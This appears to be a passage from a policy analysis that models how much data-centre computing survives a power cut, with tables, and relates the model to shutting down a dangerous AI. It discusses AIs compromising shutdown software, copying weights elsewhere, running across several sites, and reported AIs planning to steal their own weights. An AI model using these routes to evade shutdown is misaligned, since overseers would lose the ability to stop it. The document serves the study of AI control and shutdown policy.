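| Off-grid | At least 1,000 MW | None | Nothing changes |

As of mid-2026, about 2 gigawatts of this kind of generation was running at four US projects, according to Thomas. Three-quarters of it, 1,498 megawatts, was at xAI's Colossus 1 and 2 data centers in and around Memphis. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 360 megawatts, and a Vantage data center in Sterling, Virginia, had 132. Thomas expects around 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues also expect about 3 gigawatts, but they count the computing load rather than the plants'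 capacity.

Developers have announced far more. Thomas counts 59 US projects with about 90 gigawatts planned, but 60 percent of that exists only as announcements or early plans. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites a count of 189 gigawatts of gas plants planned for on-site use. Holbrook and colleagues counted only binding equipment orders and found 75 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects much less to be running by 2030, about 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

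These plants have their own reliability problems. The Vantage site in Sterling ran on diesel for almost 24 hours in July 2026, apparently because its gas turbines had failed, judging by Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The Abilene site reportedly went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. The IEA calculates that for a data center to get reliable power from its own gas plants, they must have 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs.

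Large batteries are also becoming common. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, partly to smooth out swings in AI loads. Verrus, a Google spinoff, designs data centers around software and batteries instead of generators, according to Uptime Institute. How long batteries can replace the grid depends on how much energy they store, which the gigawatt figure doesn't include.

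Developers may also want their own power plants so that a grid operator can't cut off their electricity. A Texas law passed in June 2025 lets ERCOT disconnect loads of more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress, and Thomas thinks it may have encouraged companies there to build their own generation. An off-grid site has no grid supply to cut, so someone who wanted to stop its computers from outside would have to shut off the gas and then wait for any backup diesel to run out.

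## How long would a power cut take to stop computation?

If a utility cut the power to a typical mix of large data centers and nobody did anything else, about half of their computing would probably still be running two days later. About a tenth would stop within a minute, at sites with no backup for their main chips. After a week, about 6 percent would still be running if no sites could get fuel deliveries, or about 39 percent if most could. Several inputs to these estimates are guesses, and other plausible values put the two-day figure anywhere from 3 to 92 percent.

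### The formula and its inputs

The estimate sorts data centers into six classes by what they have when the grid fails: no backup for the main chips, batteries only, about 12 hours of fuel, about 48 hours, a week or more, or a power plant of their own that can carry the whole load. The share of computing still running after t hours is the sum over the classes:

share still computing = sum of (class share × chance that backup starts × chance of lasting t hours × fuel factor)

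The class share is the class's part of all computing, measured by power draw. The fuel factor is 1 while the tanks have fuel. After that, it is the fraction of sites that get a delivery in time, or 0 if there is no resupply. The chance of lasting t hours is e^(−hourly failure rate × t), the formula that NREL's researchers use for one generator, applied here to a whole site.

In the table, the low inputs stop computing soonest and the high inputs keep it going longest.

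| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with no backup for main chips | 20% | 10% | 3% | Assumed |
| Share with batteries only | 10% | 5% | 2% | Assumed |
| Share with about 12 hours of fuel | 45% | 25% | 10% | Assumed |
| Share with about 48 hours of fuel | 20% | 50% | 60% | Assumed |
| Share with a week of fuel or more | 3% | 5% | 15% | Assumed |
| Share with their own power plant | 2% | 5% | 10% | Assumed |
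| Chance that backup starts | 95% | 98% | 99.5% | Assumed, guided by measurements of single generators |
| Chance of failing in each hour | 1% | 0.3% | 0.05% | Low and middle: a count of failures with an assumed correction; high: calculated from generator measurements |
| Actual load as a share of design load | 100% | 75% | 50% | Assumed; measured at 70 to 80% of rated power for AI training machines |
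| Sites that get fuel in time, if deliveries continue | 25% | 75% | 95% | Assumed |

The class shares are the weakest inputs because nobody has counted the sites in each class. Most fuel figures published by large operators are between 30 and 70 hours, so in the middle case half of all computing is in the 48-hour class. But operators with small tanks have little reason to publicize them, so in the low case 45 percent of computing is at the 12-hour minimum.

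At full load, the 12-hour and 48-hour classes run for 12 and 48 hours. At 75 percent load they run for 16 and 64 hours, and at half load for about 22 and 87, with the same 10 percent allowance for lightly loaded engines as before. A class counts as stopped once that time has passed.

A well-maintained generator is available and starts about 98.5 percent of the time. The middle input of 98 percent for a whole site assumes that the benefit of spare generators and the harm from shared faults roughly cancel out. The mass transfers in Virginia can't confirm that figure. If the 3,800 megawatts that left the grid in July 2026 belonged to 100 sites and none of them lost any servers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, by the standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials.

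The estimate uses the same starting and hourly failure rates for sites with their own power plants as for diesel sites, because nobody has published separate figures. This probably understates how often sites with their own plants fail, given the reported turbine trouble at Sterling and the outages at Abilene.

The estimate counts a failed site as stopped for good, although some operators in the record repaired their generators within hours. In that respect, it understates how long computation would continue.

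### Correcting for failures that nobody reported

An estimate based on operators' statements would make backup power look almost perfect, because operators publicize their successes and rarely explain their failures. After the Iberian blackout, eight companies told DCD or posted that their Spanish sites had stayed up, while M247 disclosed a generator failure only in a status log.

A better method is to divide the known failures by the number of all data centers in the area, including those with no reported outcome. Spain and Portugal had about 197 operating data centers. Specific accounts describe three sites losing power, and a typical site was probably off the grid for about ten hours. That gives a failure rate of about 1.5 percent over ten hours, or 0.15 percent an hour.

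This figure is too low if other sites failed without anyone reporting it, and Beck Peccoz's talk suggests that some small ones did. The middle case uses 0.3 percent, which assumes that half of the failures became public. The low case uses 1 percent, which assumes that about 20 sites went down and only three became known. The high case uses the generator measurements instead. A site that has eleven well-maintained generators and needs eight of them has about a 92 percent chance of running for a week without repairs, which is equivalent to a failure rate of 0.05 percent an hour.

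Uptime Institute's survey after Hurricane Sandy offers a rough check because it didn't rely on what operators chose to announce. About a quarter of respondents running on generators shut down or moved their work. If they typically ran on generators for three or four days, about 0.3 to 0.4 percent shut down or moved work each hour. Flooding raised that rate and the respondents' good preparation probably lowered it, so the middle input looks reasonable, though neither source is good enough to determine it precisely.

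The correction makes only a modest difference after two days without resupply. With the uncorrected rate of 0.15 percent, 55 percent of computing would still be running, compared with 51 percent in the middle case. If only one failure in ten had become public, 29 percent would still be running.

Better data may come from the United Kingdom, where the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require many data center operators to report serious incidents. Data centers there have never had to meet minimum legal standards for resilience, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. The bill would cover sites with a rated computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for companies that run a data center only for themselves, and the communications regulator Ofcom would oversee them, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. National counts of failed transfers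 would be far more useful than press releases, but they wouldn't include fuel levels unless Ofcom asked for them.

### The results

The table gives the share of computing still running at each time.

| Time since the cut | No resupply: low | No resupply: middle | No resupply: high | Resupply: low | Resupply: middle | Resupply: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% | 90% | 97% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
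| 1 hour | 66% | 83% | 94% | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 21% | 80% | 94% | 31% | 80% | 94% |
| 2 days | 3% | 51% | 83% | 12% | 67% | 92% |
| 7 days | Under 1% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 39% | 84% |

One minute into a power cut, only the sites without backup have stopped, because batteries are still powering the rest. By one hour, the sites with only batteries have stopped too, along with those whose generators never took over.

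For the middle figure at two days, the 48-hour sites, the sites with a week of fuel and the sites with their own plants still have fuel, and together they make up 60 percent of computing. Multiplying that share by the 98 percent chance that backup started and the 86.6 percent chance that it lasted 48 hours gives 51 percent of computing still running. With resupply, three-quarters of the 12-hour class also keeps running, which adds about 16 percentage points.

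In the middle case without resupply, half of all computing has stopped after about 54 hours. Ten hours later the 48-hour tanks run dry, and only about 8 percent of computing is still running. With resupply, half has stopped after about three and a half days, and equipment failures cause most of the later losses.

The two-day figure depends heavily on fuel and load. If sites ran at full load instead of 75 percent, with every other middle input unchanged, it would fall from 51 to 8 percent, because the 48-hour tanks would be empty. The same would happen if operators kept their tanks only 60 percent full, as Equinix normally did in Europe before 2022. Swapping the shares of the 12-hour and 48-hour classes would reduce it to 30 percent. Reducing the chance that backup starts, from 98 to 95 percent, would lower it by less than two points. An operator's fuel records would therefore narrow this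 estimate much more than better data on generators would.

The estimate for sites built for AI needs different class shares. One illustrative mix, also a guess, is 35 percent of computing with no backup for its main chips, 5 percent with only batteries, 10 percent with 12 hours of fuel, 30 percent with 48 hours, and 20 percent with its own power plant. With the other inputs at their middle values, 65 percent would still be running after a minute, 57 percent after 12 hours and 42 percent after two days. Half would have stopped by 16 hours. Without any diesel deliveries, 12 percent would still be running after a week, twice the share in the general mix, because sites with their own plants don't need diesel. A single known site could be far from these averages. For example, GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta could stop within seconds, while an off-grid campus could be unaffected.

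### When an operator protects one workload

The table measures all computing, but someone trying to stop a dangerous AI cares about one workload, which the operator could switch off last.

An operator could cut the site's load to about a fifth of its design level, roughly as the Texas Advanced Computing Center did during Uri. A tank that holds 12 hours of fuel at design load would then last about 55 hours, and a 48-hour tank about nine days, again assuming the generators burn 10 percent more fuel per kilowatt-hour. With middle values for the other inputs and no resupply, the protected workload has about a 72 percent chance of still running after two days and a 36 percent chance after a week, compared with 6 percent after a week in the main table.

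These chances might be a little low, because a site that needs only a fifth of its generators has far more spares. But the operator can't shrink the workload without slowing it down, and if a training run uses most of the chips in the building, there is little else to switch off. The calculation fits a colocation or cloud site better, since a model serving users there might take up a small part of the load.

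### Why a fixed 12-hour limit is pessimistic

Shreedhar and colleagues also needed backup durations to estimate which European internet exchanges would go offline in a long blackout. They used three classes: 15 minutes (for buildings with only batteries), 12 hours and 48 hours.

In their basic case, every building has exactly 12 hours of fuel. They simulated a split of the European grid that cuts power to buildings holding 51.7 percent of "IXP presence", which counts each exchange in each building as one unit. Nothing goes offline for the first 12 hours, and after that all 51.7 percent does. They also tested mixes of backup supply, using assumed rather than measured shares of buildings. If half of the buildings have only batteries, a two-hour power cut takes 25.8 percent offline. If a quarter have 48 hours of fuel instead of 12, a 16-hour power cut takes 38.6 percent offline.

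Shreedhar and colleagues call the 12-hour assumption the pessimistic end of their range. Under that assumption, all 13 exchanges that operate only in Spain would have gone offline in the Iberian blackout, although eight operators kept their data centers in the region running.

The rule leaves out the larger tanks and earlier local restoration that helped those sites. It also leaves out that sites run below their design load and can reduce their load further, which stretches 12 hours of fuel to more than two days in the example above. With the middle inputs and no resupply, 56 percent of computing is still running after 16 hours, compared with none under the rule.

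The rule is slightly too optimistic for short cuts because it leaves out generator failures. Under the rule, a site with 12 hours of fuel is certain to survive a 2-hour cut, but with the middle inputs its chance is about 97 percent.

### How a deliberate cut differs from an accident

After an accidental blackout, people work to restore the grid. Most of the blackouts in the record ended within two days for most sites, so generators often had to run no longer than that. A deliberate cut would last as long as the authority behind it wanted, and generators would eventually run out of fuel unless someone refilled their tanks.

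A power cut to one site would leave the roads, phones and fuel terminals around it working. The resupply columns are therefore more realistic for a targeted cut than for a hurricane, unless a government steps in.

A government could forbid suppliers from delivering diesel to the site, in which case the columns without resupply would apply. The ban would be easy to enforce at a 1-gigawatt campus that needs about 170 tanker loads a day, and much harder at a 5-megawatt site that needs fewer than one. A government could also order the operator to switch off its generators, but an operator willing to obey that order would presumably also obey an order to switch off the servers.

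If a legal process gave the operator several days' notice, staff would have time to fill the tanks, as TRG did before Uri. At 75 percent load, a tank sized for 48 hours at full load lasts about 38 hours if it is 60 percent full and 64 hours if it is full.

The operator's aims are also less certain than after an accident, when every operator tries to keep the servers running. An operator that was merely confused by the cut, or partly sympathetic to it, might stop much sooner. The historical record includes only operators who were trying to keep running, so it can't be used to estimate how much sooner.

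### When the operator cooperates

If the operator agrees to stop, backup generators and their fuel hardly matter. Staff can end the jobs through software or open the breakers that feed the servers, which should take minutes. The Texas Advanced Computing Center took a day to shut down most of its machines only because it let running jobs finish.

Software can stop computation even faster. OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The servers that run the models use each job's ID to check with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, which helps Control Room handle the volume of requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the servers refuse all research requests. OpenAI uses separate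 systems to take down the models it offers to customers.

Recent proposals for an AI "kill switch" mostly rely on this kind of cooperation, backed by law. A bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow, suspend or shut down models that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the technical ability to shut them down.

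In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems they use or deploy. His amendment limits these powers to an AI security or operational emergency. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a similar amendment in September 2026 and said the government lacks a clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown.

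The estimate matters when these methods fail, which could happen if the company refuses to obey, nobody at the company can be reached, or the AI has compromised the software that is supposed to stop it. In the last case, the staff might still be willing to go into the building and open the breakers by hand. A power cut by the utility alone is the slowest option at most sites with full backup, and its main advantage is that nobody inside the building has to agree to it.

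### Moving the work elsewhere

Two days on generators is plenty of time to copy a model to another site. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link would copy in about 27 minutes. A site with ten minutes of battery and no generators could send a little over a third of it. A site with no backup power would have no time to send any of it, but developers often keep copies elsewhere.

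The copy is useful only where there are enough chips to run it. A large training run would need another large cluster, and few companies have one idle. A finished model that answers users needs far fewer chips and may already be running in several regions. If so, cutting the power to one building just sends its requests to other regions.

A power cut stops an AI that runs at several sites only if all of them stop. Suppose it runs at five sites, each with the middle estimate's chance of still computing, and each stops independently of the others. Without resupply, the chance that all five have stopped is about 3 percent after two days and 74 percent after a week. With resupply, it is 8 percent after a week. In practice, one company's sites probably have similar backup, so they are more likely to stop or keep running together than this calculation assumes. Some might also be in countries where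 the government ordering the cut has no authority.

### The debate over unplugging AI

The best-known assessment of last-resort options, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), does not cover a power cut. The paper, written for the research organization RAND, considers an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat and has already spread around the world or is about to. It examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose these because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

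The paper excludes cutting power to data centers because it is a more local option, but Vermeer says the excluded options are "likely critical elements of an overall strategy" for countering rogue AI of various kinds. The paper concludes that none of the three global options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one.

The five-site example supports Vermeer's decision to exclude power cuts from that scenario. Power cuts are more promising earlier, while the AI still depends on a few known buildings. Large AI campuses are hard to hide and can't be moved quickly, and a power cut doesn't depend on software that a capable AI might have compromised. But if the site had backup power, a utility that cut its grid supply would usually have to wait days for the servers to stop.

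*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives two reasons why unplugging an AI might not work. One is that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue, and have explained away incidents in which their AIs planned to steal their own weights. The other is that an AI smarter than people would hide its plans until it had escaped, perhaps to a data center in a hostile state or to stolen computers running smaller copies.

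The first reason is an argument for giving someone other than the company the power to act, but backup generators limit what that person can do without the company's help. If a company runs its site on diesel for three days while its lawyers challenge the order, the cut has mostly given the two sides time to negotiate. The second reason is a more serious objection, because even an immediate shutdown would be too late if the AI had already left. Its weight depends on whether an AI could escape unnoticed and find enough computing power elsewhere, and blackouts provide no evidence on either question.

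The LessWrong essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, prompted by a question from UK Foreign Office officials, lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: it gains power quickly, it does so unnoticed, it has redundant parts, people depend on it, it can defend itself, and it can spread. The essay also notes that software engineers already design systems to keep working if someone unplugs some of the machines.

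The estimate covers only part of one of these properties, redundancy. Speed makes a slow shutdown more dangerous, because an AI that needed only hours to do serious damage could do it well within the 54 hours it takes to stop half of the computing in the middle case. The essay suggests faster shutdown mechanisms for servers or data centers as a "minor palliative" for this problem. That seems too dismissive for sites with full backup, where a mechanism that worked in minutes would remove almost all of the delay.

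Dependence on AI affects whether anyone would order the cut. The essay's author expects people's growing economic and emotional reliance on AI to be the most immediate obstacle. Cutting power to a colocation facility could eventually stop hospitals' records systems or banks' payments along with the AI. An authority could avoid most of that harm if it could identify the racks running the AI and had the operator's help.

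The UK government rejected a kill switch on 11 September 2026. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). That is a good objection to a national switch as protection against every dangerous AI, since many of the largest models run abroad, but a weaker objection to a power to shut down a particular system in a British data center. A government that wanted such a power could make shutdowns much faster by requiring operators to test their shutdown procedures in advance, including turning off the generators.
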